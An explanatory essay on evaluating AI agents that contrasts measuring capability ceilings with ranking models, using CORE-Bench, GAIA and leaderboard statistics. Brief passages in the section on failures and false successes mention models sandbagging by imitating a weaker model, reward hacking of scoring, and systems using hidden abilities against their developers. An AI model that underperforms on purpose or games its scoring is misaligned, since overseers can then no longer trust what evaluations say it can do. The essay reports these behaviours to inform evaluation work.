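# Measuring what an AI agent can do and ranking which agent is better

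## Two questions an evaluation can ask

An AI agent is a computer program in which a trained neural network works through a task in many steps, such as finding and fixing a bug in someone's code. Evaluators measure how good an agent is by giving it tasks and scoring the results. Some want to know how much the agent can achieve when conditions favor it, because they must judge whether it could take over a job or do serious harm. Others want to know which of several agents does better under the same conditions, usually because they must pick one. Both groups tend to read the same published scores.

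In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) trace much of the current confusion about AI test scores to treating different aims as interchangeable. They distinguish a builder's check that a change has not broken anything, a user's ranking of models to choose from, and a scientist's attempt to measure what the field can do. The builder's check is also a ranking, with the old version and the new one as its two entries. If a model drops 20 points on a test after its developers refresh the training data, the drop matters far more to them than the score itself.

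### The parts of an agent and of a test

Suppose someone asks an agent to book the cheapest direct flight from Boston to Denver next Friday, leaving before noon. The agent's model is a trained neural network that takes in text and puts out text, so it cannot open a website on its own. The scaffold, which many engineers call the "harness", is the software around the model that gives it tools, manages its memory and runs its loop of actions. The scaffold sends the model the request and a list of tools, such as a flight search and a payment form. When the model outputs a search command, the scaffold runs the search, adds the results to a running record and sends the record back to the model. The loop repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished.

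A test of an agent measures the model and the scaffold together, as Anthropic's January 2026 engineering guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, states. A weak result on the flight task may come from the model confusing Friday with Saturday, or from the scaffold cutting off the list of flights after the first ten.

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The token budget is the number of tokens a model may read and write on a task before the evaluator stops the run. An agent with a small budget might run out of tokens while it is still comparing fares.

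One booking is too little evidence to judge an agent, so evaluators build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring, run the same way on many agents. A booking benchmark might hold 200 requests. A leaderboard is a published ranking of models or agents by benchmark score. Scoring needs care even for a task as simple as booking a flight, because an agent's last message may read "Your flight has been booked" when no reservation exists. Anthropic therefore distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome, here the state of the airline's database.

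### One score, two uses

The same agent can succeed at a task on Monday and fail at it on Tuesday, because a model's output varies from run to run. Each task therefore has a probability of success, and the score is the average of those probabilities over the benchmark:

S(m, s, b, T) is the probability that model m succeeds with scaffold s and token budget b, averaged over the tasks in T.

A published score is an estimate of S from a limited number of runs. The notation is useful mainly as a reminder that S has four inputs, since a statement like "This model scores 50%" specifies only the model.

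The capability ceiling of a model is the highest value of S over a stated range of scaffolds and budgets:

C(m) is the maximum of S(m, s, b, T) over all scaffolds s in the range and all budgets b up to a limit B.

The range has to be stated, and it has to be realistic. With no limits on it, it would include a scaffold that contains the answers, or one that forwards every hard step to a human expert, and every model would have a ceiling of 100%. Elicitation is the work of searching the range for the best performance, by prompting, tools, scaffolds, larger budgets or further training. (Further training changes the model itself, so a ceiling that allows it covers m and its close relatives.)

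The evaluator can rank models without this search by fixing one scaffold, one budget and one set of tasks, then ordering the models by S.

The answers to the two questions can differ widely. In a toy example, models X and Y take the same benchmark with the same token budget. Three scaffolds are available, and the evaluator uses scaffold A for both models.

| Scaffold | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
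| A (shared) | 50% | 45% |
| B | 60% | 55% |
| C | 40% | 80% |

X is better than Y by five points on the shared scaffold. (The figures here are exact; with real results, leaderboard statistics are needed to judge whether a five-point gap is more than chance.) When the question is how much each model can do, X can reach 60% and Y can reach 80%. All of these results are correct, and they don't conflict because they answer different questions.

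They support different decisions. A travel company that has built its booking system around scaffold A and has no plans to rebuild it should buy X. But suppose the tasks are steps in a cyberattack, and a safety team has promised extra safeguards for any model that can pass 70% of them. Y needs those safeguards because it reached 80% with a different scaffold. A team that relied on the leaderboard would see Y in second place, 25 points below the threshold, and wouldn't add them. The travel company could make the opposite mistake by buying Y for its 80% score, even though Y would do worse than X in the company's system.

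The ranking also may not hold under a different scaffold. X leads with scaffolds A and B, but Y leads by 40 points with C. Such reversals also occur on real benchmarks, including CORE-Bench. Comparing the models' highest scores instead puts Y first, 80% to 60%. That comparison is legitimate, but it is fair only if both models had the same range of scaffolds and the same amount of elicitation. If Y's developer spent three months tuning scaffold C and nobody spent even a day on X, some of the 20-point gap is due to the extra tuning.

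### Why a success tells more than a failure

No evaluator sees the whole table. Suppose the safety team tries Y only on scaffolds A and B, and its best score is 55%. This score is Y's demonstrated performance. It is a lower bound on the ceiling, because the maximum over some of the scaffolds cannot exceed the maximum over all of them. Trying C could raise the demonstrated performance but cannot lower it. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) calls it a commonplace of AI evaluation that tests give only a lower bound on capability. The usual explanation is under-elicitation, measuring less than a model can do because the test setup held it back.

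*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a definition from the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, under which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". A failed run therefore doesn't prove that the system lacks the capability, because the system may not have "tried". For this reason, the same literature distinguishes competence, which is having the ability, from performance, which is showing it on a given occasion.

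Agents can fail for many reasons that have little to do with ability. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) list a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep bots out), a limit on how many requests a website accepts, and a fragile button or menu. Any of these could prevent the Denver booking. Such failures are spurious, meaning their cause is easy to fix and is not a lack of ability. Some come from the test itself. Anthropic reports that an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, found tasks that asked for a script without saying where to save it, while the grader looked in one particular place. It advises that when a leading model fails a task in all of a hundred trials, the task is most likely broken. It also describes a flight-booking problem that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" by finding a loophole in the airline's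 policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

How much a failure should count against an agent depends on how likely the test setup was to bring out the ability. Suppose an evaluator starts with even odds that an agent has a certain ability, and e is the chance that the setup would bring the ability out if it were there. An agent without the ability always fails. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the agent has the ability despite failing is (1 − e)/(2 − e). This is 9% with a careful setup (e = 0.9) but 41% with a careless one (e = 0.3), which is not far below the initial 50%. One genuine success raises the probability to 100% whatever e is.

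A failure is therefore evidence, but its strength depends on e, which is hard to know. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart argue that no principled method exists for telling whether an evaluator has elicited a model's abilities as well as possible, and that more thorough testing of the current kind cannot solve this problem. They accept that a serious elicitation effort fairly imitates what a misuser would do, since only the abilities that people can bring out of the model matter for misuse. But they add that a system acting on its own against its developers' wishes might use abilities that no human tester ever found. A model may also underperform by design. *What Lies Beyond Perception* cites work by van der Weij and colleagues in which fine-tuning made models imitate the ability profile of a weaker model.

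*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes a similar position in slightly softer words, saying that current tests are "not yet sufficient" to rule out a given harmful ability. The word "yet" differs from Barnett and Thiergart's position because it treats the gap as a research problem. The document calls for better methods of eliciting specific abilities and of inferring rare or suppressed ones.

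All of this assumes that the successes are genuine, and some are not. Test questions leak into training data. An agent can exploit the scoring instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. A human can step in at the critical point, and Kapoor and colleagues warn that without careful records of such interventions, a headline result can overstate what the agent did alone. If an evaluator tries twenty scaffolds a few times each and reports the highest score, that score is probably too high, because the winning scaffold is likely to have had lucky runs. Running that scaffold again and reporting only the new runs removes this bias.

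### Two meanings of "upper bound"

The phrase "upper bound" causes trouble here because evaluators use it for two things that sit on opposite sides of the ceiling.

Kapoor and colleagues use "upper bound" for the best performance an agent reaches when it has ample resources and some help past incidental obstacles. They contrast this with average performance, and the term makes sense in that contrast because the best case is the top of the observed range. Logically, though, the best case is a lower bound on the most the agent can do, since an agent that did something once can do at least that much.

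Barnett and Thiergart use "upper bound" to mean a level that the agent cannot exceed. Mathematicians use the phrase the same way, and a safety team needs this kind of bound before it can call a model harmless. Barnett and Thiergart's claim that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds does not contradict Kapoor and colleagues, who use the phrase in a different sense when they set out to find "upper bounds" by experiment.

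In the toy example, a team that has tried Y on scaffolds A and B could report "an upper bound of 55%". That figure is the team's best result so far, but it is 25 points too low as a limit on what Y can do.

In an early 2025 request for research proposals, the funder Open Philanthropy wanted evaluations to aim for "reliable upper bounds on AI agent performance within available budgets". "Upper bounds" reads most naturally as a limit, but "within available budgets" weakens the claim considerably. Evaluators can at least approach a limit on what an agent can do with $500 of computing and existing scaffolds, by searching hard within that range and checking whether the score still rises, but they cannot establish a limit on what the agent could ever do. Even the limit for a fixed budget is an estimate, since nobody can try every prompt. A footnote in the same document lists efforts to "upper-bound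 model performance" among the things needed to show that a risk is real. There, the best performance demonstrated is a better fit for the meaning, because showing that a risk is real requires a demonstration. Using "demonstrated performance" for the best result and "capability ceiling" for the limit avoids the ambiguity.

### Average success and success in repeated tries

The score S is an average: it gives the chance that one try at a typical task succeeds. For some purposes the chance that at least one of several tries succeeds is more useful. If a single try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, then all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. At least one succeeds with probability

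1 − (1 − p)^k.

Pass@k is the probability that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, pass@10 is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

Which figure matters depends on how much harm a failed try does and on whether anyone can recognize a success. A traveler wants the right ticket the first time, so the average success rate is the figure to use. For agents that deal with customers, Anthropic recommends a stricter figure, the probability p^k that all k tries succeed. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time gets through three bookings without an error only 42% of the time. The probability of at least one success is most useful when checking is easy and failures are harmless, as when a programmer runs ten candidate repairs through an automatic test and keeps the one that passes. It is also the right figure for an attacker who needs only one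 way into a computer system and loses little when an attempt fails. The 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries is of no practical use if nobody can tell which answer is right.

The formula applies to each task separately, and using it on a benchmark average can give a very misleading result. For example, two agents that both average 10% on a ten-task benchmark would tie on an ordinary leaderboard, but they may not benefit equally from more tries. If one agent has a 10% chance of solving each task, it solves 65% of them on average when given ten tries at each. If the other always solves one task and never solves the remaining nine, it still solves 10% with ten tries.

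An agent that succeeds on 10% of tries will fail ten times in a row 35% of the time, so ten straight failures are a poor reason to conclude that an agent cannot do a task. An evaluator who wants a 95% chance of seeing this agent succeed at least once needs 29 tries.

Those tries cost money, which is one reason the two kinds of evaluation have diverged in practice. Ten tries use roughly ten times the tokens of one, so comparing one model's pass@10 with another's single-try average gives the first model a larger budget and breaks the rule of equal conditions. Kapoor and colleagues point out that only averages require large samples. Someone who wants the best case may do better spending the whole budget on one hard task. Their example is an experiment at Anthropic in which agents wrote a C compiler, a program that turns code into a form a computer can run, for about $20,000. Running a benchmark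 of a hundred such tasks once would cost about $2 million per model.

They call trials of this sort open-world evaluations: one or a few long, realistic tasks, which evaluators judge mainly by reading what the agent did. They acknowledge that such trials "cannot cleanly rank models", because two runs of the same agent can differ more than runs of two different agents. They also note that a single success may be weak evidence about a typical attempt, and recommend publishing pass@k for a large k, or the success rate per dollar, alongside the best case where that is affordable. The philosophers' definition also required an agent to succeed *reliably*. One success in thirty tries proves that the agent can complete the task, but calling this an ability requires either a higher success rate or an easy way to discard the twenty-nine failures.

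### The same distinctions in human testing

Psychologists faced versions of these problems long before anyone tested an AI agent. The Institute of Medicine's *Psychological Testing in the Service of Disability Determination* (2015) credits the American psychologist Lee Cronbach, in works of 1949 and 1960, with separating tests of maximal performance from measures of typical behavior. An intelligence test measures maximal performance because it asks people to solve problems as well as they can, while a personality questionnaire measures typical behavior by asking what they would commonly do. A person's best effort on a test day and their habits at work are poor guides to each other.

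Evaluating agents raises the same difficulties as maximal tests of people. A maximal test means little unless the person tries, so clinical psychologists include short effort checks among their other tests. Time limits also affect what a test measures. On a pure "speeded" test, everyone would get every answer right given enough time, while on a pure "power" test everyone has enough time, so only knowledge and skill affect the score. Most real tests mix the two, and one rule of thumb is that 90% of test-takers should finish 90% of the questions. A token budget limits agents in a similar way, so if half of an agent's failures are runs that hit the limit, the benchmark is largely a speed test.

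Cronbach's distinction concerns the conditions of a performance, while another, from the American educational psychologist Robert Glaser, concerns what a score is compared with. Glaser tested trainees for bomber crews during the Second World War. ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement*, an article on the history of the idea, describes the methods of the time as aimed chiefly at comparing test-takers with one another. Such a comparison doesn't establish whether a trainee can do the job, since even the best trainee in a weak class may be unable to do it.

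Glaser distinguished two kinds of measure in a 1963 article. *Limited aspects of reality* (Fulcher and Svalberg, 2013) quotes his definitions: criterion-referenced measures "depend upon an absolute standard of quality", and norm-referenced measures "depend upon a relative standard". A driving test is criterion-referenced, since the candidate passes or fails without learning how other drivers did. A college applicant told she is at the 60th percentile has a norm-referenced score. Glaser and Klaus had already used the term "criterion-referenced" in 1962, with the example of a machinist, who may be an apprentice, a journeyman or a master. Each level implies specific tasks that the machinist must be able to do, and a test of those tasks gives information "independent of the performance of others".

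A leaderboard is norm-referenced, while a judgment about whether an agent can carry out a cyberattack is criterion-referenced. A norm-referenced test can also measure maximal performance. A college entrance exam ranks people on their best performance, and a leaderboard would do the same for models if each ran on its own best scaffold. The question "which agent is better?" therefore needs to specify whether the agents are compared at their best or on a shared scaffold.

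Fulcher and Svalberg complain that later testers reduced Glaser's "criterion" to a pass mark on a test, when he had meant performance in real-world activities. A threshold of 70% on an AI benchmark is a pass mark in this sense. It becomes a criterion only if someone has studied the real activity and shown that the benchmark's tasks represent it.

Ranking agents and measuring what they can do also call for different tasks. A test that ranks people needs questions that some pass and others fail. A criterion-referenced test doesn't, and after good teaching everyone may pass. Similarly, once every leading model can complete a step of a cyberattack, that step no longer helps rank them, so a leaderboard's maintainers have good reason to drop it, even though it may be the most important result on the list for the safety team.

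## CORE-Bench: one shared scaffold, two different answers

In the toy example, model Y came second on the shared scaffold but would have come first on a scaffold that suited it. Much the same thing happened on the CORE-Bench benchmark to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025.

### What CORE-Bench asks of an agent

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published papers. It uses 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine whose code and data are public. The agent gets the files behind one paper, has to make the code run, and then answers questions about the output. For example, it may have to report a neural network's accuracy at a certain point in training, or a correlation that appears only in a plot. The agent passes a task only if all its answers are right.

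CORE-Bench has three levels of difficulty. On the hardest, CORE-Bench Hard, the agent has only a README file for guidance, so it must work out which software libraries the code needs, install them and find the right command. Half of the papers are for developing agents and the other 45 are for testing them, so each test task is worth 2.2 percentage points.

The choice of scaffold affected scores from the start. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the general-purpose scaffold AutoGPT solved 6.7% of the hard tasks. Siegel and colleagues read through the failures and spent a few days turning AutoGPT into CORE-Agent, which checks the format of the agent's final report and adds hints to the prompt, such as telling the agent to install all the libraries before running any code. The same model then solved 21%, the best result at the time. The team guessed that stronger models would need fewer such adjustments.

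### Why the leaderboard shares scaffolds

CORE-Bench later became part of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, run by a team at Princeton University. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) surveyed earlier results on their nine benchmarks and found only two on which anyone had run four or more of their chosen models with the same scaffold. On the other seven, anyone comparing the published scores of several models was usually comparing scaffolds too.

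Their remedy was software that lets an evaluator vary the model m in S(m, s, b, T) while holding the scaffold s and the tasks T fixed. They used it to make 21,730 attempts at tasks with nine models, for about $40,000. Because some benchmarks cost thousands of dollars per model, they ran most combinations only once.

A shared scaffold ranks models fairly only if it suits them all about equally well, and the team's own data already gave some reason to doubt that it does. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of website tasks, Anthropic's models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold, while OpenAI's did better with SeeAct.

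### The events of December 2025

In late November 2025, the team published its first result for Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard. The model scored 42% with CORE-Agent, the shared scaffold. Opus 4.1, from August, led the leaderboard with 51%.

A few days later, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini told the team that Opus 4.5 did far better with Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold for programming. The team spent three days checking this. On December 3, team member Sayash Kapoor (2025) confirmed in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that the model scored 78%, solving 35 of 45 tasks instead of 19. The score rose to 95% after the team corrected faulty grading by hand, and the team declared the benchmark solved.

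Carlini also submitted runs of three other Anthropic models. The leaderboard's pages for *CORE-Agent* and *Claude Code* give these scores, all from automatic grading:

| Model | CORE-Agent | CORE-Agent, high reasoning | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 42% | 78% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 38% | 44% | 62% |
| Sonnet 4 | 29% | 33% | 47% |
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% | 42% |

"High reasoning" means the model could write up to 4,096 reasoning tokens. Opus 4.1 ranks first of the four on the shared scaffold and last on Claude Code.

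Each score comes from a single run, so small differences are unreliable. Opus 4.1 led Opus 4.5 by four tasks on CORE-Agent, but it also lost four tasks when it was allowed more reasoning. The result on the shared scaffold was therefore weak evidence that the older model was better. The 16 tasks that Opus 4.5 gained by switching to Claude Code are much less likely to be due to luck. Higher spending doesn't explain the gain either, since the run cost $87 on Claude Code and $169 on CORE-Agent by the leaderboard's accounting, which ignores discounts for repeated text.

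The score of 42% correctly measured how Opus 4.5 performs inside CORE-Agent, but it was a poor measure of whether agents can reproduce research at all, which Siegel and colleagues had built the benchmark to find out. This mattered because the team had kept a private set of further papers and planned to start using it once an agent passed 80%. With the shared scaffold, the best agent was 29 points short of that threshold. Even the 78% from Claude Code fell just below it, so the team needed both the better scaffold and the corrected grading to see that it was time to start using the private set.

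### Why the grading errors stayed hidden

To grade numerical answers, Siegel and colleagues had run each paper's code three times and accepted anything inside a 95% prediction interval, the range where a further run should fall 95% of the time. For three runs with mean x̄ and standard deviation s, the usual formula is

x̄ ± 4.30 × s × √(1 + 1/3),

which is about five standard deviations either way. If the three runs give 0.912, 0.915 and 0.918, answers between roughly 0.900 and 0.930 pass. But code with no randomness in it gives the same number every time. Then s is zero, the interval shrinks to a point, and an agent can fail because its computer rounded the last decimal place differently. Only 17 of the benchmark's 181 questions have answers that vary between runs.

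Other tasks had vague wording, and the grader rejected reasonable readings of it. In some cases Opus 4.5 used a correct method that the benchmark's designers had not thought of. In all, Kapoor reports, the team marked the answers to eight tasks as correct by hand. It deleted a ninth task because the paper's code downloads data from a web address that no longer works. This left 42 successes in 44 tasks. (Adding eight to the original 35 gives 43, so either one of the eight had already passed or the deleted task had counted as a success. Kapoor doesn't explain the difference.)

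When a grader rejects correct answers, the problem is hard to notice until agents produce many of them. In 2024 the best agent failed about 35 of the 45 tasks, mostly because it couldn't get the code to run or couldn't find the right result, so a handful of grading errors would have been easy to miss. Opus 4.5 with Claude Code failed ten, few enough to check one by one, and only two of those turned out to be real failures. Kapoor concludes that automatic grading was good enough for the first 80% of the benchmark, but that the last 20% needed a person.

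The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard gives a hand-checked score for this entry only. Its 78% is therefore the score to compare with another model's 51%, rather than its hand-checked 95%, since some of the other model's failures may be spurious too.

### What might explain the jump

Kapoor offers two hypotheses and commits to neither. One is that Anthropic tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code. The other is that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, hinder stronger ones.

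Neither explanation fits all the numbers. Sonnet 4 is not in the 4.5 series, yet it gained at least 13 points from Claude Code. If detailed instructions mainly hold back strong models, Opus 4.1 should have gained more than Sonnet 4, but it gained nothing. The leaderboard's second shared scaffold is a generalist one without hints for CORE-Bench. If the hints were the only problem, Opus 4.5 should have done better with that scaffold, but its page, *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, lists a score of 33%. The two scaffolds differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive. A direct test would be to rerun Opus 4.5 on CORE-Agent with only the hints removed.

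Tuning a model and a scaffold to each other is a plausible business strategy. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who analyzed the leaderboard's data, point out that Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust Claude Code to how Claude behaves, which no outside company can easily copy. They say their data cannot show whether Anthropic has done this.

The team had assumed what Kapoor calls a "loose coupling" between models and scaffolds. After this episode, it began to consider choosing scaffolds to suit particular models and asking outsiders to contribute good ones. It also decided to open the private test set and to try agents on real papers at a large scale. Kapoor asked AI companies to disclose the scaffold behind every score they publish. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* has since paused adding new models, and its site now has a dashboard of agents' reliability.

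"Solved" describes only the benchmark, and reproducing papers in general is harder. Siegel and colleagues took their papers from CodeOcean, a website where researchers share code that is ready to run, and kept only those whose code finished within 45 minutes. They did this because checking an ordinary paper can take hours. But *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticizes the choice as a clear bias toward projects that already reproduce. In a 2022 challenge for machine-learning papers with public code and data, human volunteers could fully reproduce only 18 of 28.

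### A controlled comparison on GAIA

One benchmark and four models from one company could be a special case. In June 2026 an independent researcher, Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, published a more systematic comparison. GAIA is a benchmark of questions for a general assistant, which call for searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Starace used 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 harder ones from Level 2, and gave each of five models three attempts at every question with each of three scaffolds:

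- ReAct, the standard loop, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting.
- Planner-Actor-Rater, in which one role divides up the task, a second carries out the parts, and a third reviews the work and can ask for changes.
- Planner-then-executor, in which the model first writes a full plan without any tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

The main measure is the gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst scaffolds. A fault in the connection to Anthropic's models aborted many of their runs, so Starace calculated the gaps with and without those runs.

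| Model | Level 1, aborted runs left out | Level 2, aborted runs left out | Level 2, aborted runs counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points | 20 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Chance alone will produce a gap of a few points between the best and worst of three scores, because the gap can't be negative. GPT-5.5's gaps may be little more than chance. The large gaps are not due to chance. For example, Opus 4.7 answered 56% of the Level 2 questions correctly with ReAct and 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater.

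Before collecting any data, Starace predicted that the strongest models would depend least on the scaffold. The Claude models fit this prediction on the easy questions, where the gap between scaffolds shrinks from 25 points for Haiku, the smallest, to 3 for Opus, the largest. But on the hard questions, Opus has the biggest gap of all. A statistical test confirmed that scaffolds affect the models differently, but the pattern contradicted the prediction. The maker of the model seems to matter more than its strength, since Planner-Actor-Rater clearly beat ReAct on Level 2 for Anthropic's models but not for Google's or OpenAI's. Under-elicitation may therefore not go away as models improve.

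Starace acknowledges several flaws in the study. ReAct had a web browser where the other two scaffolds had a search tool, and it had no text editor, so the 28-point gap reflects the difference in tools as well as in scaffold structure. Also, only 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs finished, which left half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and level incomplete. Leaving out the aborted runs is reasonable, because a broken connection is a spurious failure, but it doubles Opus's gap and affects the ranking. With Planner-Actor-Rater on Level 2, Opus leads Gemini 84% to 75% if aborted runs are left out, but drops to roughly 69% and falls behind Gemini if they count as wrong.

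Starace had also planned to turn on the models' reasoning mode but left it off to control costs. So none of these scores is close to the best the models can do, and the gaps might be different with reasoning on.

Gemini's results give the cleanest comparison, because it completed all its runs and two of its scaffolds had identical tools. On Level 2, it scored 75% with Planner-Actor-Rater and 86% with planner-then-executor. This 11-point difference comes from the scaffold's structure alone, and it is larger than the gap between many neighboring entries on a leaderboard.

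Starace compares the 28 points with an earlier result by Pimpale and colleagues, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of programming tasks with little elicitation and 62% with a lot. But Starace also cites a large study by Gringras in which scaffolds had little effect on how safe models appeared, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found no clear gain on its own tasks from Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. Changing the scaffold can make a very large difference, but an evaluator can't know in advance whether it will.

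### A common scaffold or each model's best

People who run leaderboards can respond by keeping one scaffold for every model, accepting that it will suit some better than others, or by running each model on the scaffold that suits it best. Gundlach and colleagues recommend using one fixed scaffold, the one people will use in practice, to measure typical performance, and taking the best of several scaffolds to measure a system's maximum performance.

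A common scaffold is not fully neutral, because its designers had particular models in mind. CORE-Agent's original hints addressed mistakes that agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini made in 2024. A model that makes other mistakes gets less help from these hints, and a model trained inside another scaffold has to work with unfamiliar tools. The ranking may therefore not carry over to other scaffolds. Gundlach and colleagues found that the order of the models changed substantially between scaffolds on most of the benchmarks they examined.

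Running each model on its best scaffold brings back the problem of unequal elicitation. Opus 4.5 got its 78% because a volunteer took an interest in it. Nobody submitted a run of OpenAI's GPT-5 on Codex, so GPT-5 stayed at 27%. The method favors large developers that build their own scaffolds and developers willing to spend more on each task. It also rewards cheating built into a scaffold. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues spent about $1,000 on runs with the official scaffold of TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, before discovering that its prompt contained examples from the test itself.

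Some newer leaderboards have moved toward the second approach. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of 122 long professional tasks, Opus 5.5 with Claude Code and Kimi 3.1 Pro with Kimi Code both score 43.4%, and GPT-6 Astra with Codex scores 42.6%. This is the natural comparison for a customer choosing between complete products. It is much less useful for comparing the models themselves, because both the scaffolds and the budgets differ. Opus wrote 21.5 million tokens, about four times GPT-6 Astra's 5.1 million.

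The best solution is to run every model on every scaffold and publish the whole table, so that readers can look up the scores on one scaffold or each model's best score. But this is expensive. One run of Opus 4.1 on CORE-Bench Hard cost between $332 and $510, and the Princeton team skipped the model on Online Mind2Web because they expected a bill of about $20,000. Starace suggests running at least one alternative scaffold, which is cheaper. If the score changes a lot, readers know that it depends on the scaffold, but if it doesn't, a third scaffold might still change it.

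### How far published evaluations lag behind

The leaderboard's figure for Opus 4.5 was out of date within about a week. Academic papers take far longer to appear, and many readers treat them as evidence of what AI can do now. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) tried to measure the delay in *Frontier Lag*. They searched a research database for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 and found 18,574 that test language models on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law and programming. For each paper, they compared the strongest model tested with the strongest model publicly available at the time of testing.

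The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmark scores into one number and sets GPT-5 at 150. On this index, the median gap across the 12,668 papers that could be scored was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months apart, differ by 7.9 points. The gap is growing by about four points a year.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Only 18% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could analyze state when testing took place. For the rest, they assumed it took place 180 days before publication. Assuming a full year shrinks the median gap to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raises it to 14.84. In the 746 scorable papers that do give a date, the median is 3.52. Those papers may be more careful than most in other ways, so the true figure for the whole literature could well lie between 3.52 and 10.45.

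The index ranks models but doesn't account for how well each paper elicited its model's abilities. A weak scaffold or a switched-off reasoning mode would add to the gap, and readers usually can't tell whether either applies. Among papers that tested models with a reasoning mode, 21% state anywhere in the text whether it was on. Among those that tested models able to use tools, 6% state whether the model had access to them. Yet about half of all abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" or language models in general rather than the model tested.

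Gringras and Salahshoor found no evidence that papers reporting failures are more likely to use old models. They didn't repeat the experiments with newer models, so they cannot say how many conclusions would change. They propose a checklist for authors. Its core items are the exact model version, the kind of capability the paper makes claims about, and whether reasoning was on. They estimate that this would take about two sentences in most papers.

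## What leaderboard data can and cannot rank

Opus 4.1 beat Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench when both used the shared scaffold, but lost when both used Claude Code. Such reversals might be rare, or so common that most published model rankings depend on the choice of scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) investigates this using results from 22 agent benchmarks. Nearly all the data come from the nine benchmarks in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which cover 29,923 attempts at 1,117 tasks by 54 models with 13 scaffolds. (A model with two reasoning settings counts as two models.) The other 13 benchmarks come from Harbor Index, a collection of hard tasks from many existing benchmarks. They have only three to eight tasks each, so they serve as a check on the main results.

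### Splitting up the variation in scores

The method, generalizability theory, goes back to a 1972 book by the psychologist Cronbach and three colleagues. It treats a test result as the sum of several influences and estimates how much each one varies. On an agent benchmark, some models are better overall, some tasks are harder, and some scaffolds work better. These influences also interact. A model may be unusually good at one task (a model–task interaction) or work unusually well with one scaffold (a model–scaffold interaction). The remaining variation is the residual, which includes the luck of a single attempt.

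Only part of this variation affects a ranking of models. If every model attempts the same hard task or uses the same poor scaffold, all the scores fall but their order stays the same. The interactions change the order because they help some models and not others.

Each attempt either passes or fails, so Hardy and colleagues measure the influences in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, and adding 1 to the log-odds raises the chance to 73%. A model variance of 1 means a typical model is about 1 log-odds unit above or below the average.

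Rank reliability is the share of the variation in models' average results that comes from lasting differences between the models. If every model attempts t tasks once with each of s scaffolds, it is

R = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model–task)/t + V(model–scaffold)/s + V(residual)/(t × s)],

where V stands for variance. The numerator is the signal, and the denominator adds three sources of error to it. The formula divides the model–task variance by the number of tasks, because a model's good and bad matches with particular tasks average out over many tasks. It divides the model–scaffold variance by the number of scaffolds only, so more tasks do nothing to reduce this error. The residual is new on every attempt, and the number of attempts is t × s. On the log-odds scale its variance is π²/3, or about 3.29, which is the variance of the logistic distribution that links log-odds to passes and failures.

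Suppose the model, model–task and model–scaffold variances are all 1. With one scaffold and 50 tasks,

R = 1 / (1 + 1/50 + 1 + 3.29/50) = 0.48.

Other designs give these values:

| Scaffolds | Tasks | Attempts per model | Rank reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 0.49 |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.50 |
| 4 | 12 | 48 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 0.78 |

In this example, 48 attempts spread over four scaffolds rank the models far better than any number of attempts on one scaffold.

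R is also the squared correlation between the models' measured results and their lasting abilities. If abilities and errors follow bell curves, an R of 0.50 means the results put a random pair of models in the right order 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An R of 0.78 raises this to 84%.

### Agents and models on the same leaderboard

A customer who buys a finished agent doesn't care whether the model or the scaffold deserves the credit. In a ranking of whole agents, differences between scaffolds count as signal, and so do good matches between a model and a scaffold. They move to the numerator:

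R(agents) = A / [A + (V(model–task) + V(scaffold–task) + V(residual))/t],

where A is V(model) + V(scaffold) + V(model–scaffold). If the two new variances, for scaffold and scaffold–task, are also 1, then 50 tasks give 3/3.106, or 0.97. The same 50 tasks gave 0.48 for ranking models on one scaffold.

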